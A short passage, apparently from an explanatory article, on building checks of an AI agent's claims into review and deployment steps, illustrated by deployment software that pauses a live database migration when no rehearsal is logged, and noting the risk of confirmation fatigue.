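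When a mistake would be hard to undo, a sentence saying that a check was not made may not be enough, wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues recommend building questions about an agent's claims into a team's existing review, testing and deployment steps. The company in the migration example could set its deployment software to stop before changing the live database if the log has no record of a rehearsal. The developer would then have to run one or confirm that she wants to go ahead without it. She could hardly overlook the missing rehearsal, but if the software stopped her for every trivial change, she would probably learn to confirm without reading.
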